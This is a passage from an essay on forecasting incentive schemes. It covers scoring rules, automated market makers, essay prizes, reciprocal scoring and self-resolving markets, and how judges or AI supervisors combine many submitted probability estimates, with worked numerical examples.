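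|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.34 | −0.51 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.68 | −3.91 | −0.24 |

Honesty gives the submitter the highest expected payment for any belief, not just 80%. If she believes the probability is b and submits the estimate p, her expected payment is b ln(p/q) + (1 − b) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). She can't change the part that depends on the old estimate q. As p rises, the expected payment changes at the rate b/p − (1 − b)/(1 − p), which is positive while p is below b, zero at b, and negative above it, so she does best by stating b. If she agrees with q, she leaves it unchanged and earns nothing.

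The organiser's costs are also capped. Suppose one person moves the estimate from 50% to 80%, another moves it from 80% to 90%, and the verdict is yes. They earn ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12, for a total of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, because the 80% cancels out. An organiser who starts at 50% never pays more than ln 2, or about $69, on a claim, however many people take part. If the organiser checks one claim in ten and multiplies rewards by ten, the limit is $693 for each checked claim.

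Judges often give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a version of the payment that weights the amounts for yes and no by the final probability of each. If the verdict is 70%, moving the estimate from 50% to 80% pays 0.7 × 0.47 − 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.05. Submitters then do best by stating the verdict they expect on average.

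Few submitters will want to work through any of this, and they may not need to. Lehmann finds that telling people honest answers maximise their reward reliably improves accuracy, even if nobody explains the formula. In one experiment, people who gave away real earnings donated 44%, while people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77%. A third group, told that honesty would maximise their reward, said 47%. Lehmann worries that this statement is often untrue in schemes without a verdict. With random checks and a proper scoring rule it is true, at least for submitters who don't mind risk.

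### The same payments in a market

In the comments on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, one of the experimenters showed that payment by improvement is equivalent to a prediction market with an automated market maker. This is a program that always offers to buy or sell contracts, at prices that follow a formula. One kind of contract pays $1 if the verdict is yes, and the other pays $1 if it is no. If traders have bought y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, the total they have paid depends on the function

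C = m ln(e^(y/m) + e^(n/m))

where m determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. A trader pays the increase in C that the purchase causes. The price of one more "yes" contract is e^(y/m) / (e^(y/m) + e^(n/m)), and the prices of the two contracts always add up to $1, so they can serve as probabilities.

Suppose m is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price of "yes" is 50 cents. A trader who believes 80% keeps buying until the price reaches 80 cents. That happens when e^(y/100) = 4, which takes 138.6 contracts. They cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = $91.63. If the verdict is yes, the trader receives $138.63, a profit of $47. If it is no, the trader loses the $91.63. The submitter gained or lost the same amounts by moving the estimate from 50% to 80%.

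### When nobody can lose money

The trader in this market pays $91.63 before anyone knows the verdict. A contest that only gives out prizes collects no such stake, and if the organiser cancels all losses, honest reports no longer maximise expected winnings. A submitter who believes 80% then expects 0.8 × ln(p/0.5) from reporting p, which is highest when she reports 100%. Someone who knows nothing about the claim and believes 50% would earn nothing from an honest answer, but expects $35 from reporting 100%.

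A commenter on the 2019 experiment raised this objection, and one of the experimenters replied that the log score is proper and limits what anyone can win. That is true, but the payments are proper only if losses count. An organiser can make losses count without collecting any money by paying participants a fixed fee large enough to cover the worst loss. If estimates have to stay between 5% and 95%, the worst move loses 2.94 units, so the fee would be $294 for each scored claim. An honest move from 50% to 80% gains only $19 on average. Most of the money would therefore go to people for taking part, and careful work would hardly affect their earnings. The commenter also foresaw that, on an open platform, such a fee would pay people to sign up and answer at random.

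Deposits avoid this waste, but random checks make them large. If one estimate in ten is checked and rewards are tenfold, the submitter would have to deposit $916 to move a single estimate from 50% to 80%. The 2019 organisers took no deposits and relied on being able to exclude people who acted in bad faith. For a more open system, one of them suggested that new users should earn trust through good forecasts before they could earn money. That seems the most practical answer, although newcomers would work unpaid.

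Failing to collect losses costs the organiser more when submitters can use fake accounts. Suppose a submitter uses a second account to push the estimate from 50% down to 5%, and then moves it to 80% from her own. If losses count in full, the trick gains her nothing. On a yes verdict, for example, the fake account loses $230 and her real one gains $277, which leaves her with the same $47 she would have made by moving the estimate straight to 80%. But if the organiser doesn't collect losses, she keeps the whole $277 if the verdict is yes, and the $64 that the fake account won if it is no.

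### Paying for arguments

The 2019 experimenters point out that their bonus for beating the aggregate discouraged people from sharing evidence or tips and from correcting one another's obvious mistakes. They add that several people might do the same research separately. Payment by improvement discourages sharing somewhat less. Once a submitter has moved the estimate as far as she thinks right, later changes don't affect her payment for that move, so she can explain her reasons without losing money on that claim. She may still keep quiet if the same information would be useful on other claims. Someone with a good argument who can't turn it into a probability earns nothing.

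The experimenters wanted to reward information and estimates separately, so that some people could do research and others could turn it into estimates. One idea was to show a comment to a random half of the submitters and pay its writer according to how much better that half did than the other half. Suppose half of the tram submitters see the former rail regulator's comment about the safety certificate. Their estimates average 25%, while the other half's average 50%. If the panel's verdict is 20%, the improvement is 0.2 × ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.19, or $19 at the earlier rate.

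This method needs many people. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and each half contains ten submitters, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 9 points, so many comments would earn or lose money by chance. Releasing comments one at a time, and paying for the change that follows each, avoids splitting the group. But if two people have found the same fact, the one whose comment is released first gets all the credit. The experimenters also considered letting submitters vote on comments, with more weight for voters who have good records. Votes are easy to collect, but they may reward a comment for being pleasant to read.

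If judges read the comments, a more direct measure is how much the comments improve the judges' own estimate. The tram panel's estimate went from 65% to 20%. The people whose arguments caused this change earn ln(0.8/0.35) = 0.83 units if no tram runs and lose 1.18 if one does. The panel would have to decide how to divide the payment, and the outcome would have to be known within a reasonable time.

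### Prizes for changing the judges' minds

When events won't settle a question soon, an organiser may be tempted to pay people for changing the judges' estimate. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its judges' estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any job a person can do, at the same cost or less. Nick Beckstead, then at the fund, supplied the starting probabilities, including a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AGI with catastrophic results if someone developed it by 2070. An analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund set similar thresholds for estimates of when AGI would arrive.

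Entrants had reason to wonder whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit they had been wrong. The fund therefore planned a second panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who would read some of the most popular or most recommended entries. If they thought an entry deserved a large prize that the fund hadn't given it, its writer would get at least $200,000. This was a sensible protection against stubborn judges, but an essay could still win by misleading the superforecasters.

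Nobody learned how well the contest would have worked. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

The thresholds would have rewarded one-sided argument. Suppose an essayist knows of one consideration that would move Beckstead from 15% to 36%, and another that would then bring him back to 20%. An essay with only the first would win $500,000 but leave him with a worse estimate than an essay with both, which would win nothing for crossing a threshold. A commenter on the announcement described this incentive and some related oddities. For example, two essays might together move the judge past a threshold that neither would have reached alone, and only the one he read second might win the prize.

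The commenter proposed paying for each shift in proportion to its size, such as a fixed sum per bit of information. Another commenter replied that small shifts are worth disproportionately little. If a funder divides a budget between two scenarios according to their probabilities, a one-point shift moves about 1% of the money to a use that is about 1% better. A ten-point shift moves 10% of the money to a use about 10% better, so it is worth about a hundred times as much.

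Paying in proportion to how far the judges' estimate moves would remove the sudden jump at the threshold, but it would still reward movement in the wrong direction. An essayist could be paid for a misleading argument, then paid again for refuting it under another name. It might help to give critics a month to reply and pay only for the change that remains. Paying for improved accuracy would be better still, but accuracy can't be measured until the outcome is known. The question about AGI by 2043 was two decades from an answer, and no one could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. Lehmann gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which a forecaster whose employer pays only if it stays in business has every reason to say that the risk of bankruptcy is zero.

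Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor to the contest. It had no thresholds, so an essay could do well without changing any judge's estimate by a set amount. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the assessment and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%. The judges' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, assuming AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't aim their essays at one person's views. The drawback is that entrants may not know which of a judge's assumptions to address, which several people had complained about in the Future Fund contest.

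Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries and paid a total of $225,000 to six of them. The announcement doesn't give any judge's estimates from before and after reading the entries. When a reader asked how much the organisation's views had changed, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the judges' position.

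It is hard to tell from this whether the prizes were worth the money. The judges may already have known the best arguments or been too hard to persuade, or the essays may have been unconvincing. Open Philanthropy could have asked each judge to write down a probability before and after reading each finalist. This would have cost very little compared with the prizes, and would at least have shown which essays changed whose estimates, and by how much.

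### Paying without a verdict

Some schemes pay people according to other forecasters' estimates instead of a judge's verdict. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same work and report the result.

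People can also agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to win, provided that everyone who does it reaches the same answer.

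Private information is another problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams miss very little. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, they all miss it only 0.5% of the time. This answer is much weaker when submitters predict a small trusted panel, because three judges would all miss the article 73% of the time.

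In the main test of reciprocal scoring, researchers recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group had no incentive to be accurate, the second earned money under a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes, and the third earned money for predicting what a team of superforecasters would say. In ten forecasting tasks, the third group was about as accurate as the second, and both were more accurate than the first. Lehmann adds that the second and third groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

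Lehmann objects that this wasn't quite the method Karger and colleagues propose, because the participants predicted a separate group of experts instead of one another. The participants had good reason to think the superforecasters would be close to the truth. This makes the experiment more useful to the foundation, because it is a large randomised test of paying ordinary people to predict a trusted group. The payments also made participants more accurate about the world. The experiment doesn't show what happens when submitters can anticipate how the trusted group will be wrong.

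In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' answers were fairly similar, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting ranking of policies looks sensible in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, and two teams that share a mistake will also agree. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest also using the method to grade explanations, by having top forecasters predict how insightful their peers will find them, which could be another way of paying for arguments.

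Srinivasan and colleagues propose a self-resolving market that combines this idea with payment by improvement. Submitters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier estimates and give a new one. After each estimate, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final estimate is then used in place of a verdict. The last few submitters receive a flat fee, and those before them are paid according to how much closer they moved the estimate to the final one.

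The final submitter is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because she has seen everyone else's estimates as well as her own evidence. People who arrive just before her get a flat fee because they might otherwise exaggerate to influence the estimate that determines their pay. An earlier submitter's exaggeration has little effect on the final estimate when enough people with independent information come between them and the final submitter. If an organiser wants about forty scored submitters and ten on a flat fee, the market should close with a probability of 1/50, or 2%, after each estimate. A submitter then has an 18% chance of being among the last ten. If everyone lazily repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous estimate, so the only money they get is the flat fee.

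Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that submitters are rational, start from the same prior and have independent evidence. People who have all read the same newspaper report don't have independent evidence. Honesty also isn't the only equilibrium, and nothing outside the market anchors the final estimate. If submitters expect later submitters to raise the estimate for a bad reason, they can profit by raising it first.

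When they published their 2023 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design with real people, and they call such tests the most important next step. One real market ended in a similar way. Psychologists had been betting on whether published findings would replicate, and when the replications took too long, the organisers paid out at the final prices. None of the participants objected, and the market predicted 75% of the replications correctly. But as Lehmann observes, the participants had traded expecting real results to decide their winnings, so this is weak evidence about a market in which everyone knows there will be no such results.

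A laboratory experiment on a related method, called peer betting, gives a rough idea of how much is lost without a verdict. Participants had to guess which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the chosen box as evidence. People who bet on the right answer did the most extra tasks, people who bet on one another's answers did fewer, and people on flat pay did the fewest. Lehmann concludes overall that the evidence for methods without a verdict is still too limited to recommend them for practical use.

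Srinivasan and colleagues also mention a variant for organisers who have a few people they trust. These people can take the last places in the market, where they see every earlier estimate before giving their own honest view. Earlier submitters have a reason to be honest because trusted people will decide the final number. This variant brings back the trusted panel, which now has to decide how much to adjust its own estimate after seeing a long list of other people's.

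## How the judges should combine submissions with their own view

The order in which judges see things is probably the easiest part of the process to get right. A panel with a pile of submissions can work in four steps:

1. Each judge writes down a prior, alone, before seeing any submissions.
2. Each judge reads the submitters' facts, sources and arguments, without their names, probabilities or conclusions.
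3. Each judge writes down a revised estimate.
4. Each judge sees the submitters' probabilities, looks for the reasons behind any large gap, and revises again.

The panel's answer is then the average or median of the judges' final estimates.

Writing down a prior before reading the submissions protects against hindsight. A judge who ends at 20% can easily persuade herself that she thought so all along, and without a record nobody can tell whether the submissions helped. It also gets a separate opinion from each of the three judges before they all read the same material.

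Removing the opinions in step 2 stops judges from counting how many submitters hold each one. In an edited list of evidence, the newspaper report that dozens of the tram submitters repeated takes up one line, the same as the missing safety certificate. Someone has to do the editing, which takes time, may lose something important and may still let some opinions through, as happened in the 2019 experiment.

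The estimate in step 3 shows how much the evidence alone changed the judge's view. If she skips it, she can't tell how much of her final answer comes from facts she has checked and how much from wanting to agree with two hundred people.

Step 4 exists because people know things they don't write down. Suppose the tram judges have reached 20%, then see that the former regulator who told them about the certificate gives the line a 45% chance. She may have left something out, perhaps that new lines sometimes open on a provisional certificate, so the judges should ask her. They should give much less attention to the crowd's average of 52%, because most of the crowd had never heard of the certificate.

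The 2019 experiment followed nearly this order but had no comparison group using a different one, so the case for the order rests mostly on these arguments. Judges who follow it may still give the submissions the wrong weight, since people may cling to their own first number.

### Ten submitters at 60%

Suppose a judge who estimates a 30% probability learns that ten submitters all say 60%. The average of the eleven estimates is 57%, but the right estimate could be much higher or lower, depending on what the submitters know and how much of that knowledge they have in common.

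The calculation is easiest in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 30% is −0.85 in log-odds, 50% is 0, and 60% is 0.41. Suppose everyone started from a base rate of 30%, and each submitter then found evidence that moved them to 60%. That evidence shifted each submitter's log-odds by 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25. If the ten submitters' evidence is unrelated, the judge should add all ten shifts to her own −0.85, which gives about 11.7, or a probability of 99.999%.

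If they all read the same article, there is only one shift to add, and the judge should say 60%. Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and a simple model covers them. Treat each submitter's evidence as a noisy reading that tends to be positive if the event will happen and negative if it won't. The noise follows a bell curve with the same variance for everyone, and any two submitters' noise has correlation r. The shift that a reading justifies is proportional to the reading divided by the variance of its noise. Averaging n readings multiplies that variance by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so the average reading justifies a larger shift than a single reading of the same size:

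combined shift = average shift × n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten submitters and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), so the ten count as about 1.8 independent submitters. The judge multiplies the shift of 1.25 by this number, adds the result to −0.85, gets log odds of 1.43, and should say 81%.

The answer also depends on where the submitters started. Suppose they started from 50%, and the judge is at 30% because of separate evidence that none of them has seen. Each submitter's evidence is then worth only 0.41, and at a correlation of 0.5 the judge should say 47%.

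| Correlation | Ten submitters count as | Answer if everyone started at 30% | Answer if submitters started at 50% and the judge has separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.999% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 99.7% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 93% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 81% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 70% | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 39% |

The model assumes the submitters are honest, well calibrated and equally well informed, and that every pair overlaps to the same degree. It also assumes the judge knows the correlation and the starting point, which she usually doesn't. The correlation in the formula is between the submitters' errors, meaning how much their evidence tends to mislead them in the same direction. Two good forecasters will often agree because both are right, so a judge who measures overlap by how closely their forecasts agree will overestimate it.

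At a correlation of 0.5, submitters count as at most two independent people, however many there are, and a thousand people at 60% would raise the answer only from 81% to 84%.

An organiser with a long record of settled questions can estimate the correlation from past errors. On a single question, a judge who reads the reasons and counts each shared source once doesn't need the formula.

### Means, medians and extremizing

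The foundation with five hundred claims has no judge for most of them, so it has to rely on a formula. If five people submit 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 80%, the mean is 24% and the median is 10%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 18%. If the lowest submitter says 0.1% instead of 5%, the median doesn't change and the mean falls by one point, but the log-odds average falls by half, to 9%. That drop is appropriate if the submitter has decisive evidence, but a bad mistake if he typed the number carelessly.

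*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the older theory that averaging probabilities suits people whose information overlaps, while pooling log-odds suits people with independent information. In practice, the median has an advantage when some of the crowd are careless. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares the median with the mean on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark with forecasts from both people and AI models. For members of the public, with about 49 answers to each question, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, with about eight answers to each question, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.111 for the median and 0.112 for the mean.

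Neither the mean nor the median can be higher than the highest submission. But if ten people with partly separate evidence all say 60%, the answer should usually be above 60%, as the table shows. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.73, an average of 60% becomes 67% and an average of 80% becomes 92%.

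Multiplying the log-odds pushes the average away from 50%, which makes sense if everyone started at 50%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) pushes it away from the prior instead. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and the submitters' average is 40%. Extremizing away from 50% lowers the answer to 33%, although the submitters evidently have reasons to think the event is unusually likely. Pushing the log-odds away from the base rate by the same factor raises the answer to 71%.

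The overlap formula also extremizes away from the prior, by a factor of 1.8 for ten submitters at a correlation of 0.5. A factor of 1.73 would suit the same number of submitters at a correlation of about 0.53. An organiser who picks a factor is therefore implicitly guessing the overlap.

The foundation should be more careful than the tram panel about extremizing, because its submitters predict verdicts, which are often probabilities themselves. If everyone correctly expects the judges to settle at 70%, extremizing by a factor of 1.73 moves that prediction to 81%. The foundation could instead choose the factor that works best on the randomly selected claims its judges have checked, although twenty-five claims would give only a rough estimate.

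### What a formula can guarantee

Judges rarely know how much the submissions overlap, so theorists have looked for rules that do reasonably well whatever the overlap. They measure a rule by its regret, which is its expected Brier score minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees everyone's evidence and knows exactly how the pieces are related.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that with two honest experts and no limits on how their information overlaps, the best regret a rule can guarantee is 0.25, which it can achieve by ignoring both experts and always forecasting 50%. To see why no rule can do better, suppose an event happens exactly when two hidden coins show the same face, and each expert sees one coin. Both experts honestly say 50%, though together they know the answer for certain. The ideal forecaster therefore scores 0, but a rule that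 uses only the two forecasts can't expect to score better than 0.25.

This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean judges should always say 50%. The coin example also shows that a formula can miss information in the experts' comments. If both experts write "my coin shows heads", a judge who reads both comments knows the answer immediately.

The guarantees are much better when the overlap between the experts' evidence is limited. If the two experts' evidence is independent given the underlying situation, a weighted sum of their log-odds keeps regret at or below 0.0255, and Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0234. The older rules they tested had a worst-case regret above 0.03. If one expert knows everything the other knows and possibly more, the best achievable guarantee is about 0.0225, even when the judge doesn't know which expert knows more.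 These guarantees are much better than 0.25, but 0.0255 is still about three-quarters of the gap between the public's median and the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench.

Neyman and Roughgarden allow more than two experts and assume diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each expert's evidence adds less when the others' evidence is already known. The coins break this assumption, because the second coin is useless on its own but decisive once the first is known. When the assumption holds, averaging is substantially better than trusting an expert picked at random, and extremizing away from a known prior gives an even better guarantee. Frongillo and colleagues still call such results quite pessimistic. In the worst case, combining any number of forecasts improves on picking one at random by only a constant factor.

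### Asking submitters about one another

Frongillo and colleagues suggest getting around these limits by asking submitters what they expect other submitters to say. Suppose three people estimate how many weeks late the tram line will open. All three have read the ministry's announcement, which points to a delay of four weeks. Each also knows one private fact. The first person's fact adds one week to the delay, the second's adds three and the third's subtracts two. Counting the announcement and each private fact once gives the correct estimate of six weeks. The submitters report 5, 7 and 2, which average 4.7. Adding the reports gives 14, because that counts the announcement three times.

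The organiser asks the first submitter to predict the second submitter's report. He knows nothing about the second submitter's private fact, so his best guess is 4, the part they share. The organiser subtracts 4 from each report, which leaves the private facts of 1, 3 and −2, and then adds these to the shared 4, counted once, to get 6. The organiser can pay the first submitter more the closer his guess is to the second submitter's actual report, so he has a reason to answer honestly.

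In more complicated cases, any group of submitters may share information that the others lack. Frongillo and colleagues prove that asking as many questions as there are submitters is still enough to recover all the information. With fewer questions, the worst-case loss is proportional, so asking five questions with ten submitters could lose half of the possible improvement. Some of the questions also require submitters to reason about what many other people believe, which few real submitters could do well.

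The method is exact for quantities like weeks of delay, where the effects of separate facts add up. It's approximate for probabilities, because someone who has found evidence that an event will happen should also expect other people to have found some. Still, asking each submitter one extra question ("what will the average answer be?") takes little effort. If a submitter says 20% and expects everyone else to say 60%, she probably knows something the others don't, or thinks she does, and the judges should read her reasons first.

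A long record of each submitter's estimates can also help the judges work out what each one knows. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with three equally common kinds of case. One expert can't tell the first two kinds apart, and says 30% for both and 70% for the third. Another can't tell the last two apart, and says 10% for the first kind and 60% for the others. Because both experts are calibrated, the true rate for the first kind must be 10%, and since the first two kinds average 30%, the rate for the second must be 50%. So when the experts say 30% and 60%, the right answer is 50%, while their average is 45%. A foundation that checks hundreds of similar claims might be able to learn such patterns, but a panel with one question about one tram line doesn't have enough cases to learn them from.

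### An AI judge with ten forecasts to read

A judge who reads the reasons behind forecasts can in principle beat any formula for combining them. Alur and colleagues tested this directly with a language model as the judge, using the AIA Forecaster, an AI system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. They ran the same forecasting program ten times on each of the 498 ForecastBench questions. Each run did its own news search, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. A supervisor model then read all ten outputs. The researchers compared three versions of this supervisor with simple averages.

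| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reasons about the ten and gives its own number | 0.1168 |
| Simple mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor searches for evidence, and replaces the mean only when highly confident | 0.1125 |

Two of the three supervisors did worse than the simple mean. Alur and colleagues examined the written reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The supervisor that had to pick one of the ten forecasts did no better than the three worst on 7.2% of the questions. Picking one forecast also loses the benefit of averaging out errors across all ten.

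The successful supervisor instead listed the points on which the ten forecasts disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened before, and ran new searches to settle them. It then gave a revised probability and rated its confidence that the revision was in the right direction as high, medium or low. The revised probability replaced the mean only if that confidence was high.

This suggests that a human panel should treat the average as the default, spend its time on disagreements, and depart from the average only after finding evidence that settles one. The tram panel did this when it looked up the certificate in the public register. A judge who only rereads everyone's opinions and forms an impression may well produce a worse forecast than the average.

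The evidence for this lesson is fairly thin, though. The best supervisor improved on the mean by only 0.0015. The score for a single forecast differed by more than that between two of the study's comparisons (0.1182 and 0.1199). Single forecasts are noisier than averages of ten, so this doesn't show that the gain was luck, but it suggests caution.

The successful supervisor could search, and it fell back on the mean when it was unsure. The supervisor that only reasoned had neither advantage. Perhaps it would have been as accurate as the mean if it had been allowed to keep the mean on most questions. Because the successful supervisor did extra searching, a fairer comparison would be with an average of ten forecasts that had the same amount of additional searching.

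A simple formula produced gains roughly four times as large as the supervisor's. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, a value they took from Neyman and Roughgarden. Averaging the ten forecasts' log-odds and extremizing the result scored 0.1085. Platt scaling, a closely related correction, scored 0.1076 with the same factor. The gains arise partly because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, and may be 60% when the evidence supports 85%. But the superforecasters' medians also improved with a factor of about 1.7, so this tendency isn't the only cause.

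The study reports 0.1076 both as the score of the complete system, supervisor included, and as the score of Platt scaling in a comparison that starts from the simple mean, so it is unclear whether the supervisor added anything after the correction. An organiser with ten AI forecasts and very little time should probably extremize first and add a supervisor later, as long as she can check the extremizing factor on settled questions of the same kind. Extremizing worsens the score whenever the average is on the wrong side of 50%. If an event happens after an average forecast of 40%, the correction lowers the forecast to 33% and worsens its Brier score from 0.36 to 0.45.

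The ten submitters in this study were copies of one model, so they are a poor substitute for two hundred strangers. They share most of their background knowledge, none has specialist experience such as having worked for a regulator, and none was trying to mislead the supervisor. The models are also old. The main system used OpenAI's o3, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, AI models have since roughly matched the best human forecasters on that benchmark. A stronger supervisor might be able to improve on the mean by reasoning alone, without searching. Every forecast was also about real events, so the study doesn't show how well a model would combine predictions of a judge's verdicts.

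### Whose estimates to count

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots answer some of the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

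The points are a hundred times the difference in log scores. If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, a team 12 points behind them would have given it about 62%, and a team 0.26 points behind would have given it 69.8%. Adding 264 weaker bots therefore made the forecasts a good deal less accurate.

This comparison would be misleading if Metaculus had picked the ten bots that did best on the same questions it used for the comparison, because some bots in any large group do well by luck. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus avoided this by ranking the bots only on questions that the professionals didn't answer. It used the 198 such questions with valid scores, then compared the top ten bots with the professionals on 99 others. Metaculus had ranked bots this way since early 2025, so it presumably chose the summer team the same way.

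The rule removes most of the luck, but the ranking used results from the same season, which nobody could have known when the first questions opened. A foundation has to choose whose estimates to count before it knows the results, so it would have to use last season's ranking. That ranking may be less reliable because bot makers can change their programs at any time.

The large team may have done poorly partly because of how its answer was computed. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median, which can cope with a few bad forecasts but not when most are weak. Overlap among the bots probably mattered too, since Metaculus ran 65 of the spring bots itself, all with the same prompt and most apparently with the same news service. That season, the top two bots together did better than the top one alone, teams of up to about ten did similarly well, and larger teams did worse.

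A less accurate source can still be worth including if it makes different mistakes. Alur and colleagues compared their AI system with prediction-market prices on 322 markets, at five dates for each. The market had the better Brier score, 0.111 against 0.126, but a mixture of about two-thirds market and one-third AI system scored 0.106, better than either. On 76 easier questions, the AI system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and mixing in the market price made the AI system's score slightly worse, at 0.079.

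It seems sensible, then, to weight each submitter's number by her record. These weights also matter when some submitters are hostile. But a rule that admitted only people with good records would have kept out a newcomer like the former rail regulator. The judges can check an argument without knowing anything about its author, but when they receive only a number, they have to rely on the person who sent it. An organiser can therefore accept arguments from anyone and still be strict about which numbers enter the average.

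### Letting submitters talk first

Submitters could also discuss a question among themselves before the judges see anything. In some experiments on people, social influence led participants to follow one another and lowered accuracy, but in others, small groups that talked did better than a large crowd of separate individuals.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tried this with three small AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone and gave a short reason. The three then tried to agree by exchanging messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. In three of the four studies, each model then gave a private final answer.

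Discussion beat averaging in all four studies. In the first, groups of models estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar, using 14 photographs. The average of a group's three opening answers had a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.164 for the answer the group agreed on. The models' private answers afterwards were at least as good, at 0.159. When the models saw one another's numbers but couldn't discuss them, they improved less. This fits the advice to give judges reasons before numbers, though a chat between equals is quite different from a judge reading a list of evidence. The second and third studies, on judging research papers and detecting sabotage by an AI agent, gave similar results.

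The fourth study is the closest to ordinary forecasting. The models forecast the twelve group winners and the results of the 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup, making their forecasts before each round. The groups' agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 cases. Their accuracy was not significantly different from that of prices on the betting market Polymarket, although the models couldn't search for news and their training data stopped at least eleven months before the tournament.

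Still, 44 results from one tournament are few, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues don't rule out a simpler explanation. The market's favourite won 35 of the 44 contests. If the models' probabilities were too moderate, as they often are, and discussion made them more extreme, then extremizing the plain average might have achieved the same improvement without any discussion. The researchers compared the groups only with unadjusted averages, so they didn't test this.

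Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion in either of the two studies that tested this. The AIA supervisor also read the output of copies of one model, and its improvement came with new searches. Submitters who all know the same things may need new evidence more than discussion.

In three of the four studies, the best single model was more accurate than the groups. Google's model was best at counting discs and forecasting football, while Anthropic's was best at judging research papers. An organiser who has a good record of submitters' past answers to the same kind of question might therefore do better by relying on the best submitter. Without such a record, discussion between different models is a reasonable choice, because it doesn't require knowing which one to trust.

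Judges should also consider whether submitters have discussed the question with each other. Twelve submitters who have talked in four groups of three provide about four independent estimates, and fewer if the groups used the same sources. If the organiser collects everyone's answer before the discussion starts, the judges can at least see who changed their answer, by how much, and whether a new fact or just a confident colleague persuaded them.

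## How the judges' own errors pass into the result

In the foundation's scheme, submitters who are honest and respond to the payments as the organiser intended will predict what the judge will say, including her mistakes.

Take a judge who says yes to 95% of true claims, but also to 40% of false ones. A submitter who thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true can work out the chance of a yes:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565

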